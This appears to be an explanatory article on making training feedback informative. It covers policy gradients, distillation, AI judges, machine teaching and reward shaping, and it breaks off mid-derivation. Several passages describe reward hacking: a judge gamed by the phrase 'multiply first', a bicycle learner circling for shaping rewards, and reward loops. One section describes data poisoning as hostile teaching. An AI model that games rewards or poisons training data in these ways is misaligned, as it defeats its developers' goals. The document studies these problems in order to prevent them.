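# Designing AI feedback to be informative, not only correct

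## What it means for feedback to teach

In machine learning, feedback is information about a model's outputs that a training procedure uses to change the model. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, rely on it once a model has learned to predict ordinary text. A person, a checking program or another AI model judges what the model writes, and training then makes the outputs that were judged good more likely. Feedback is usually measured by its accuracy, meaning how often the judgements agree with the truth or with human opinion. But an accurate judgement can still barely change the model, or change it for the worse.

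Suppose a user asks a small language model for 5 + 2 × 3. The model writes "5 + 2 = 7", then "7 × 3 = 21". The right answer is 11, because multiplication comes before addition. All five of these responses are true:

| Response to the answer "21" | Kind of signal |
| --- | --- |
| "Wrong." | Label |
| 2 out of 10, the mark for a wrong answer with working shown | Score |
| "'2 × 3 = 6, 5 + 6 = 11' is a better answer than this one." | Comparison |
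| First step 0, second step 1 | Score for each step |
| "You added before multiplying. Work out 2 × 3 first, then add 5." | Written critique |

The learner is the model in training, and a signal is anything that training updates it on. An outcome reward is a verdict or mark on only the finished answer. Process rewards are scores for the intermediate steps. For example, the second step above earns its point because 7 × 3 is 21. A critic is a model that writes critiques of another model's output.

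Marking an answer "wrong" doesn't tell the learner whether it made a slip in arithmetic or a mistake about the order of operations. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by Kevin Lu at the AI company Thinking Machines, makes this point with the same answer, 21. The learner moves away from what it wrote without finding out where it went wrong. A comparison doesn't tell the learner whether the preferred answer is correct. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the chosen answer in preference data is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown. A teacher could truthfully prefer an answer of 12, reached by the right method with one slip, to 21.

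A written critique carries more information than a score or a preference. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders training methods by how much of a verbal judgement they keep, from the whole critique, through step scores, to a preference reduced to a single number. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains the learner to predict the critique itself, so that it can learn from every word of the feedback even when its answer failed. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proves that learning from text is no harder than learning from the reward if the text lets a reader tell good hypotheses from bad at least as well as the reward would. This guarantee is modest, and it assumes a reader who can interpret the text. Tayal and colleagues also warn that models trained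 on critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately, including the mistaken ones.

### From a score to a changed model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and then drawing one. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The model samples some answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and an update shifts the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. The process then repeats with the updated model. Answers sampled from the current model are called on-policy.

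The policy gradient is the direction of that shift:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad A(x,y)=r(x,y)-V(x)$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $x$ the prompt, $y$ an answer, $\theta$ the parameters and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the learner writes $y$. The reward is $r$, and $V$ is the learner's average reward on this prompt. The gradient of the logarithm points towards parameters that make $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ multiplies this gradient and determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. An answer with an average reward contributes nothing to the update. Adding ten points to every answer's reward doesn't change the update, because the average also rises by ten.

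An answer also has to be one the learner might plausibly write. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a simplified policy, an answer's contribution to the gradient is its advantage times its current probability. An excellent answer that the learner would write once in a million tries therefore contributes almost nothing, even with exact gradients, which include every possible answer rather than just a sample.

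In practice nobody knows $V$. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. For $G$ answers with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the advantage of answer $i$, in the form that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives, is

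$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $s_R$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. The full method also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model. With it, the 7-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeekMath* went from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set.

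Suppose the learner answers 5 + 2 × 3 four times and gets 21, 21, 11 and 21. A checker gives 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage, so the update penalizes the correct multiplication "7 × 3 = 21" as much as the mistaken decision to add first.

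If all four answers are 21, the checker correctly returns four zeros. Each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't change the learner. The reward variance, which is the spread of rewards over answers this learner is likely to give, has vanished. A slightly better learner would have learned a good deal from the same checker.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

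Distillation replaces the grader with a teacher, usually a stronger model, and trains the learner to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. In the simplest version, the learner imitates text that the teacher wrote, so it practises only in situations the teacher gets into. If, after training, it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it ends up in a situation it hasn't practised, and its errors compound.

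On-policy distillation has the learner write the answer and the teacher grade each token of it. A common measure of the mismatch is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, here for the token after the first $t$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})-\log\pi_T(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})\big]$$

In this formula, $x$ stands for the text so far and $\pi_T$ for the teacher. The divergence is zero when the learner and teacher assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the learner gives high probability to tokens the teacher rates as unlikely. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most implementations compute it only for the token the learner sampled, which takes less computation than comparing the whole vocabulary.

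A competent teacher would give "5 + 2 = 7" a low probability as an opening step, so it would penalize that step. It would not penalize "21", because it would also give 21 a high probability after "7 × 3 =". Thinking Machines found this pattern in a real case, where the learner was given a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The learner treated the question as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the misleading phrases but not the wrong final answer.

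Thinking Machines estimates that reinforcement learning with an outcome reward teaches a roughly constant number of bits per answer, however long the answer is, while distillation teaches an amount that grows with the number of tokens. Distillation can also use much less compute. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen3 team showing that on AIME'24, a competition maths test, reinforcement learning brought a model to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation brought it to 74.4% in 1,800. In its own test, Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning and then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the starting model. The copy caught up in 7 to 10 times fewer steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute.

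That last comparison slightly overstates distillation's advantage, because reinforcement learning had to discover the strategy that distillation only had to copy. Thinking Machines acknowledges this, describing reinforcement learning as mostly search. A dense signal requires a teacher that has already learned the strategy.

### Why AI models do the judging

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict those choices, and the reward model scores the learner's outputs. AI feedback replaces the people with a model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares two answers using a written list of principles. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the switch from human to AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer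 with the probability that an AI does.

The main motive for using AI feedback is cost. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that people often supply labels offline, apart from the training run, and that human supervisors may be less capable than the system they supervise. This delay in labeling matters for teaching because the learner changes with every update, and a label on last month's output may concern a mistake it no longer makes. An AI judge can assess the learner's current output.

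*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) briefly reviews evidence for and against the quality of AI labels. Lee and colleagues found that AI preferences trained models about as well as human ones did, on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, as a judge, agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that AI judges favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own outputs. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges of harmfulness can do little better than chance on material from red-teaming, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour. A bias toward long answers does more harm in training than in ranking finished models, because each training update makes whatever the judge overrates more common.

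### Correct, informative, and still serving the goal

Any feedback signal can be assessed on three separate questions. The first is whether it is correct, meaning that it agrees with the truth about the output it evaluates. The second is whether it informs a particular learner, meaning that it moves that learner towards the goal through the learner's own update rule. Work on reward shaping has turned this idea into a formal measure. The third is whether optimising the signal still serves the goal after prolonged training on it.

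The last question arises because developers can seldom write down the true reward, which is the goal they have in mind, so they train on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in. Even a maths checker is a proxy, since it usually ignores the intermediate steps and can misread the format of an answer. Gaming, technically called reward hacking, means raising the signal without improving what it is meant to measure. Thinking Machines call the reverse divergence "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour the teacher finds probable. This is reassuring only to the extent that the teacher's behaviour is the goal.

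The sum shows that the three questions are separate. A judge might give a point for legible working. All four answers of 21 show legible working, so the points are correct, but they teach nothing because they are identical. If the legibility of the answers did vary, the learner would become tidier but no better at sums.

Another judge passes any answer containing the words "multiply first". One of the four samples reads "multiply first: 2 × 3 = 6, 5 + 6 = 12", and the judge passes it, although 5 + 6 is 11. This false verdict is still useful for a learner that nearly always adds first, because the update favours the right order of operations. But if training continues, the learner can get the reward by putting the phrase above any nonsense.

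Finally, a checker might give full marks to 11, the correct answer, and half marks to every other answer. Half marks are inaccurate for 21, which isn't even partly right, and a learner that never produces 11 gets the same mark for every answer. But because only the correct answer earns full marks, fully optimising this reward would still serve the goal.

These are toy judges, but correctness and usefulness also differ in experiments. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with one best output worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and the rest worth −1. When the mediocre output started out much more likely than the best, the policy concentrated its probability on the mediocre one and stalled there. When the researchers falsely scored the mediocre output at −1, the policy moved directly to the best. They prove that, for this simplified kind of policy, the truthful reward can cause an arbitrarily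 long delay if the best output is rare enough at the start.

They then tried partial credit on a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, using prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a full point for meeting both and nothing otherwise. When one constraint was noticeably easier for the model at the start, it could end up learning only that one from partial credit, while all-or-nothing scoring taught it both. When the constraints were about equally hard at the start, both rewards tended to work. In other cases, partial credit taught both constraints quickly and all-or-nothing scoring failed. The experiment therefore doesn't support a general rule for or against partial credit, and a designer has to look at what the learner can already do.

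Researchers have proposed three ways to make feedback more informative. The first is contrast, which pairs two outputs that differ mainly in the respect that matters, so that the update acts on little besides that difference. The second is to use graded margins, which record how much better one output is than another, not only which is better. The third is to focus feedback on the learner's current mistakes, rather than on outputs it would never produce or problems it always solves.

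## A teacher who chooses the examples

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose training data when the teacher already knows what the learner should learn. Even when every example is labeled correctly, the choice of examples affects how fast the learner improves. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes machine teaching as two nested problems. The learner fits a model to the data it receives. The teacher, who knows the fitting procedure, looks for a small data set that brings the fitted model close to the target.

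A model may need training even when someone already knows the right result. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who wants students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. She knows where the boundaries lie but can't copy that knowledge into students' heads, so she has to pick rocks to show them. People who train AI models are often in the same position. They know exactly what they want a model to do, but not which parameters would make it do that.

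### Two examples instead of a thousand

Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off on a line from 0 to 1, to within 0.001. Points at or above the cut-off are positive, points below it are negative, and every label is correct. The learner is consistent, meaning it settles on some cut-off that agrees with all the labels so far.

If $n$ points are drawn at random, they lie about $1/n$ apart, and the true cut-off could be anywhere between the highest negative point and the lowest positive one. Shrinking that gap to 0.001 takes about a thousand labels. A learner that picks its own points, which is called active learning, can choose the midpoint of the remaining interval each time and so halve it with each label. Ten labels are then enough, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024.

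A teacher who knows the cut-off $\theta^*$ can teach it to any precision $\epsilon$ with two examples. *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (2021) gives them as a negative point at $\theta^*-\epsilon/2$ and a positive one at $\theta^*+\epsilon/2$. For a cut-off of 0.3 and $\epsilon = 0.001$, these are 0.2995 and 0.3005. The thousand random labels were also correct, but only the two nearest the cut-off narrowed down where the learner could place it.

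Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this count into a general measure, the teaching dimension. Let $C$ be a set of possible rules, each of which labels every item positive or negative. For a rule $c$, let $T(c)$ contain every sequence of labelled examples that fits $c$ and no other rule in $C$. Then

$$\mathrm{TD}(C)=\max_{c\in C}\ \min_{\tau\in T(c)}|\tau|$$

This number is the count of examples in the longest lesson, after finding the shortest sufficient lesson for each rule. For cut-offs on a finite grid, it is two. To prevent collusion, Goldman and Kearns required each lesson to work for any consistent learner. Otherwise, the teacher and learner could agree beforehand that showing item 57, whatever its label, means "rule 57".

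Some very simple rules are hard to teach this way, because the difficulty of a lesson depends on which alternatives the learner is still considering. Suppose there are 100 items and 101 possible rules. Under one rule, all the items are positive, and under each of the others, a different item is the only negative. To teach the "all positive" rule, the teacher has to show all 100 items, because any item left out could be the exception. Each of the other rules takes one example, its single negative. Removing the "all positive" rule from the set therefore cuts the teaching dimension from 100 to 1.

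### What a question can tell the learner

Information theory explains the gap between ten questions and two examples. One bit is the information that halves the possibilities, so picking out one cut-off among a thousand takes about ten bits. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) uses this measure to compare learners who ask questions with teachers who choose examples.

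Suppose the learner asks a yes-or-no question and gives probability $m$ to the answer "yes". A "yes" would bring $-\log_2 m$ bits and a "no" would bring $-\log_2(1-m)$. The expected information is

$$H(m)=-m\log_2 m-(1-m)\log_2(1-m)\le 1$$

The learner's expected gain from a yes-or-no question reaches one bit only when $m$ is a half. If a question has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a "yes", a "yes" would bring ten bits, but the expected gain is only about 0.01 bits. A teacher who knows the target knows which unlikely answers will turn out to be correct, so the one-bit limit doesn't apply. Even when the teacher's comparison gives the learner only a yes-or-no verdict, it can rule out three quarters of the remaining possibilities, which is worth two bits.

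Bits measure how much the learner rules out, though, and what remains can still be worse. Mirenzi and Admoni consider a learner that is working out what a person values, and they measure its alignment, the average agreement between its remaining hypotheses and the truth. If a comparison removes a share $V$ of the learner's belief, alignment changes by

$$\Delta\phi=\frac{V}{1-V}\,(\phi-\mu^-)$$

where $\phi$ is the alignment before the comparison and $\mu^-$ is the average alignment of the hypotheses removed. If those were better than average, a truthful comparison lowers the learner's alignment even though it carries plenty of information.

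In the simulations, the number of comparisons needed grew in proportion to the number of features in the person's preferences. A learner choosing its own comparisons needed about 1.6 rounds per feature to reach an alignment of 0.8, while a learner with a fully informed teacher needed about 0.8 rounds per feature. The teacher's advantage is much smaller here than in the cut-off problem, where the teacher's two examples suffice at any precision.

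### One step at a time

A neural network doesn't search for a rule that fits every label. It takes small steps down the gradient of a loss, a measure of its error on the current example. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, worked out what a teacher should show such a learner next. Call the learner's parameters $w$, the target $w^*$, the step size $\eta$ and the gradient of the loss $g$. The update is $w_{\text{new}}=w-\eta g$. Subtracting $w^*$ and squaring gives

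$$\|w_{\text{new}}-w^*\|^2=\|w-w^*\|^2+\eta^2\|g\|^2-2\eta\,\langle w-w^*,\,g\rangle$$

Liu and colleagues call $\|g\|^2$ the difficulty of the example. It depends on how wrong the learner currently is about the example, and it always pushes the squared distance up. The inner product $\langle w-w^*,g\rangle$ is the example's usefulness, which is large when the gradient lines up with the learner's remaining error. The best next example makes the sum of the last two terms as negative as possible.

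A learner has one parameter, $w$, which starts at 0 and has a target of 1. Its loss is $(wx-y)^2/2$, its step size is 0.5, and every example has the correct label $y=x$. The gradient is $(wx-y)x$, which equals $-x^2$ at $w=0$, so one step moves $w$ to $0.5x^2$.

| Example $x$ | Added by difficulty | Removed by usefulness | New $w$ | Squared distance to target (was 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
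| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.414 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 20.25 | 9 | 4.5 | 12.25 |

Of the four correct examples, one eliminates the learner's error, one halves it, one leaves it the same size, and one makes it much larger. Repeating $x=2$ doesn't help, because the learner's estimate alternates between 0 and 2. But with a step size of 0.125, each repetition of $x=2$ halves the error. The label and the learner's starting point are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the update rule.

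Experiments on simple classifiers support this. The learner converged faster on examples chosen by an omniscient teacher, which could see the learner's parameters, than on random examples. The teacher tended to start with easy examples and move on to harder ones, which is also the intuition behind choosing training problems by the learner's success rate. The learner converged more slowly when it received the same examples in random order, so part of the benefit came from the teacher's ordering.

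*Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) relaxes the demanding assumption that the teacher is omniscient. Liu and colleagues had already tried two weaker teachers. One had access only to the learner's outputs and used them to estimate how useful each example would be. It did poorly with one of the three kinds of classifier. The other used those outputs to train its own imitation of the learner, and it performed nearly as well as the omniscient teacher on handwritten digits.

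### When the teacher has the wrong learner in mind

Zhu and colleagues show how a small mistake about the learner can make a lesson miss its target. Their learner shrinks its estimate towards zero to avoid overfitting. Given one example $(x,y)$, it estimates $w=xy/(x^2+\lambda)$, where a larger $\lambda$ means more shrinkage. The target is again $w=1$, and the teacher believes that $\lambda=1$. The accurate example $(1,1)$ would give an estimate of $1/2$, so the teacher exaggerates the label and shows $(1,2)$, which would give exactly 1. But if $\lambda$ is actually 2, the learner's estimate is $2/3$.

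An honest teacher could use a larger input instead. The true example $(10,10)$ brings the learner to 0.99 if $\lambda$ is 1 and to 0.98 if it is 2, so the teacher hardly needs to know $\lambda$. Large examples don't suit every learner, though, since the same one would move the gradient learner above from 0 to 50.

A teacher's picture of the learner can start out right and become outdated. Mirenzi and Admoni had four simulated teachers take turns without seeing each other's lessons, so each wasted effort teaching things the learner already knew. The number of rounds per feature rose from about 0.8 to 1.1. It fell back to about 0.95 when the learner began each turn by showing the teacher a comparison chosen to correct the teacher's picture of it. They also had 101 people teach a simulated robot to set a table, alternating with a hidden co-teacher. These corrections also improved the robot's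 final alignment, but the effects were small.

### Language models as learners

The classical theory assumes that a learner can check an example against a rule without error. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, dropped that assumption and tested GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning set to minimal. The candidate rules were "multiple of 5", "of 7", "of 11", "of 13" and "of 17". For each rule and each number up to 1,000, they first asked the model 20 times whether the number was divisible by the rule's divisor. Then they showed it a number that fitted exactly one rule and asked which rule it was.

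Every such number is logically enough to teach the rule, but numbers that the model could reliably check led it to the wrong rule less than 10% of the time, and often never. Other numbers, equally correct, often misled it more than half the time. For "multiple of 7", the number 14 led the model to the right rule every time.

Picking one of five named rules is a limited form of learning, and stronger models make almost no mistakes on these checks. Reliable checks also helped less when the task required more inference. When the model had to combine a positive and a negative example, lessons chosen by Telle and colleagues' selection methods failed between 39% and 100% of the time.

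In *Teaching the Harness*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested a more realistic kind of teaching. The teacher, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote short procedures for the student, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The student worked through a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and limits its actions. The student's parameters stayed fixed, so it could learn only by reading the procedures. The teacher recorded where the student failed, formed hypotheses about why, and tested them with tasks that varied one thing at a time. A procedure entered the student's library only if it raised success on a few development tasks.

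Over four runs, students taught this way completed 86.46% of new tasks. Students whose teacher saw failures but built no model of the learner completed 81.04%, and untaught students completed 75.00%. The gap between the two taught groups ranged from 0.8 to 10 points across runs, so the average of 5.4 is a rough figure.

A case with a smaller student, Qwen3-8B, shows where such an advantage can come from. The student had to restock every inventory item that had run low. The teacher without a learner model told it to check each item's stock in turn, which would have worked with unlimited actions. The student ran out of actions and completed none of the inventory tasks, compared with 8.33% with no teaching. The teacher with a learner model had found that the student succeeded with two items and failed with five or more. It told the student to fetch all the stock levels in one query, and the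 student's success rate rose to 91.67%.

Liu and Wu then gave the teacher two false profiles of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one greatly overstating its ability and the other greatly understating it. None of the 48 procedures written under these profiles passed the development tasks, and the students finished at about the same level as without teaching. The teacher's effort was wasted, but the admission test blocked lessons that could have done harm. However, both profiles were extreme, and a slightly wrong one might produce lessons that pass the test but still fall short.

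Lessons also worked best for the student they were written for. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 93.3% with its own library, 83.3% with one written for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 79.2% with none. Modelling the learner didn't help every student. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, stayed at 11.7% under every condition, apparently because it couldn't carry out the procedures. The two strongest students gained no more from a teacher that modelled them than from one that didn't.

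### Rewarding explanations a student can follow

Instead of having a teacher reason about its student, developers can train the teacher on the student's reactions. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, did this at the Japanese company Sakana AI. Their teacher receives a problem together with its solution and writes an explanation connecting the two. The solution is privileged information, which the student won't have in use. In simplified form, the teacher's reward for an explanation $e$ of problem $q$ with solution $s$ is

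$$r=\log\pi_S(s\mid e,q)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(e\mid s,q)\,\|\,\pi_S(e\mid q)\big)$$

Here $\pi_S$ is the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher and $\lambda$ a weight. The first term is high when the student, given the explanation, assigns high probability to the right solution. With this term alone, the teacher could score well without explaining anything. For 5 + 2 × 3, "the answer is 11" would make the student almost certain of 11 but teach it nothing about the next sum. The second term penalises wording to which the student assigns low probability, given the question and the explanation so far. An unexplained "11" gets a large penalty if the student favours 21, while "multiplication comes first, so 2 × 3 is 6" can get a small penalty at every word. Both terms are averages with some extra weight on the worst token, so that one incomprehensible step isn't averaged away in a long explanation.

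Cetin and colleagues compared raw explanations from their 7-billion-parameter teacher with polished reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, on the same 17,000 problems. Students with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.5% on three maths and science tests after training on the small teacher's explanations, and 46.6% after training on DeepSeek-R1's. For students with 32 billion parameters, the averages were 73.2% and 71.5%. On a set of coding problems, however, the 7-billion-parameter students scored 34.6% with the small teacher and 36.1% with DeepSeek-R1.

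To check the reward, Cetin and colleagues generated 16 explanations per problem, ranked them by reward and trained a separate student on each rank. The correlation between rank and student performance was over 0.89. This is good evidence that the reward measures something that helps students learn, at least over the range of explanations an ordinary model writes. Optimising heavily for the reward is a harder test of it, and teachers trained with its two terms out of balance did produce repetitive and overlong explanations. The reward also doesn't check whether an explanation is true, so one with a false step would score well if the step seemed natural to the student and still led to the right solution.

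### The same mathematics for an attacker

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model's training data. Zhu and colleagues treat it as machine teaching with a hostile teacher, who has a target model in mind and looks for the smallest change to the data that will produce it. In their example, a spammer sends specially written emails to a filter that keeps adjusting its threshold, until it lets certain spam through. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who feeds fake clicks to a recommendation system and uses its responses to choose the next ones. Keeping a model's parameters secret may offer little protection, since their imitation teacher did well from outputs alone.

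A learner that expects its teacher to choose helpful examples is easier to mislead. If the teacher shows it a negative point at 0.2995 and a positive one at 0.3005, the learner can guess the midpoint and get the cut-off of 0.3 exactly. Sporring (2026) warns in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a review of how people correct image-labelling models, that the benefit of such trust can vanish when the teacher doesn't behave as the learner assumes. An attacker could show the same learner a correctly labelled negative at 0.25 and a correctly labelled positive at 0.95, and the learner would put the cut-off at 0.6.

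Checking the labels one by one would find nothing wrong with that lesson, but testing the learner on fresh points would show that it now mislabels everything from 0.3 up to 0.6. In their admission test, Liu and Wu likewise judge a lesson by what the student does afterwards. A subtler attack can get past such a test. Zhu and colleagues describe poisoning that plants a chosen error on a single chosen input, which would barely change an average score. For such cases, they suggest identifying the training examples an attacker would most want to alter and having human analysts look at those first.

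## Shaping rewards in small simulated worlds

In reinforcement learning, a teacher can steer the learner by choosing its rewards rather than its examples. Reward shaping means adding rewards that encourage progress towards a goal. In an early attempt that became the field's standard warning, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to keep a simulated bicycle upright and then ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*).

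Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes how a program learned to balance a simulated bicycle. At each moment, the program's inputs were how far the bicycle was leaning, how fast the lean was changing and where the handlebars pointed. It could turn the handlebars or shift its weight. The only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. Learning to balance took about 500 falls on average.

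Like the label "wrong" on a sum, the penalty for falling was correct but didn't identify the mistake, which, as Randløv notes, might have come several moves earlier. The advantage is that the trainer only needs to know which outcomes to avoid, not how to ride a bicycle.

Riding to a distant goal is harder, because a beginner almost never gets there by accident. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the program whenever it rode towards the goal, and gave no penalty for riding away. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The bicycle kept circling the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Each reward was correct, because the bicycle was heading towards the goal when it earned it, but together the rewards encouraged the program to keep circling instead of reaching the goal.

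### Bonuses that cancel out

Suppose a rider is 3 steps from the goal, moves to 2, and then goes back to 3. A naive bonus is 1 for each step closer and 0 for each step away. A potential-based bonus is the change in some measure of progress, here the negative of the distance to the goal.

| Move | Naive bonus | Potential-based bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 3 to 2 | 1 | −2 − (−3) = 1 |
| From 2 to 3 | 0 | −3 − (−2) = −1 |
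| Whole loop | 1 | 0 |

With the naive bonus, this is a positive reward loop, a route that returns to its starting point with a net gain in reward. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and ends the ride, going straight there gives 103 in total. A rider that goes round the loop 104 times has already collected more and can carry on. Developers face the same risk when they reward a language model for each step of a solution.

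Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer picks any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives each state a number. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the bonus

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for every step it has to wait. In the table, $\gamma$ is 1. Over a route of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

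$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

In this telescoping sum, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero where the route ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on where the learner started, so the learner can't increase it by choosing a different route.

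Without discounting, the loop from 3 to 2 and back earns no net bonus, but with $\gamma=0.9$ it earns 0.57. Each circuit counts for less than the one before, so a rider who goes round the loop forever collects a total bonus of exactly 3, the same as a rider who goes straight to the goal. Only the direct route also earns the reward at the goal.

The proof that the best policy doesn't change uses two standard quantities. $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward the learner can expect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest it can expect after first taking action $a$ there. With the bonus included, the second becomes

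$$Q^*_F(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

The same number is subtracted from the value of every action available in that state, so their order doesn't change and the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that the same subtraction holds for any policy, not only the best one. A policy that is close to the best with the bonus is therefore equally close without it.

Ng and colleagues also proved that a designer who adds any other kind of bonus, without knowing how the environment works, risks making a worse policy look best. A designer who knows the environment has more freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises every change to the reward that preserves the best policies of a given task. For example, a designer who knows that an action is always a mistake can safely lower its reward.

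A potential is not guaranteed to help. If the designer sets it to the distance from the goal instead of minus that distance, the bonus is +1 for each step away from the goal and −1 for each step closer. Riding to the goal is still the best policy, but the immediate bonuses push a beginner away from it.

### The potential that teaches most

The most informative potential is $V^*$ itself. With $\Phi=V^*$, the average immediate reward for an action, including the bonus, is

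$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)+\gamma V^*(s')\big]-V^*(s)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

This is the action's advantage relative to the best available action. The best action earns 0, and any worse action brings an immediate penalty equal to everything the learner would eventually lose by taking it.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so that $V^*$ is −3 three steps from the goal. Under the original reward, the learner receives −1 for moving in either direction and finds out much later which was better. With the bonus, moving closer gives a reward of −1 − 2 + 3 = 0 and moving away gives −1 − 4 + 3 = −2. A learner could therefore find the way by comparing immediate rewards, even if it had never reached the goal.

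But anyone who knows $V^*$ and the rules of the environment can already choose the best action by looking one step ahead, so designing the ideal bonus nearly requires solving the learner's problem first. Potential-based bonuses are a way of giving the learner prior knowledge. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a learner that gets these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potential built into its estimates of each action's value.

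Shaping often speeds up learning even when the potential is only a rough estimate of $V^*$. Ng and colleagues tested this in a grid where the learner had to reach the opposite corner and received a reward of −1 per step. Each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 and used the negative of that number as the potential, so a learner 10 steps away had a potential of −12.5. Shaping with this potential sped up learning, and so did shaping with half of it, which is a poor estimate of $V^*$.

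In a second grid, the learner had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Here the potential depended on how many of the five subgoals (the four flags and the goal) the learner had reached. After two, for instance, the estimated number of steps remaining was half that of the whole trip. This potential also helped, although it ignored the learner's position.

### Measuring how much a reward teaches

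A fixed potential gives the same bonuses to a beginner and to a learner that has only one mistake left. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure what a reward would do for a particular learner. They define the informativeness of a reward as the learner's true performance after it has updated on that reward:

$$I(R)=J(\pi_{\text{new}}),\qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_T}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_T(s,a)\big]$$

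The policy $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the learner after one update on the designed reward $R$. The teacher has a target policy $\pi_T$, usually the best one or close to it. The true advantage $A_T(s,a)$ is how much better or worse it is to take action $a$ once in state $s$ and then follow the target than to follow the target throughout. $J$ averages this advantage over the learner's actions in states that the target policy visits. $J$ uses the true reward, so a learner can't improve its measured performance just by collecting more of $R$.

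Computing this directly would mean carrying out a trial update for every reward under consideration. Devidze and colleagues therefore derive an approximation from the behaviour of a simple policy-gradient learner. Their one-step criterion is

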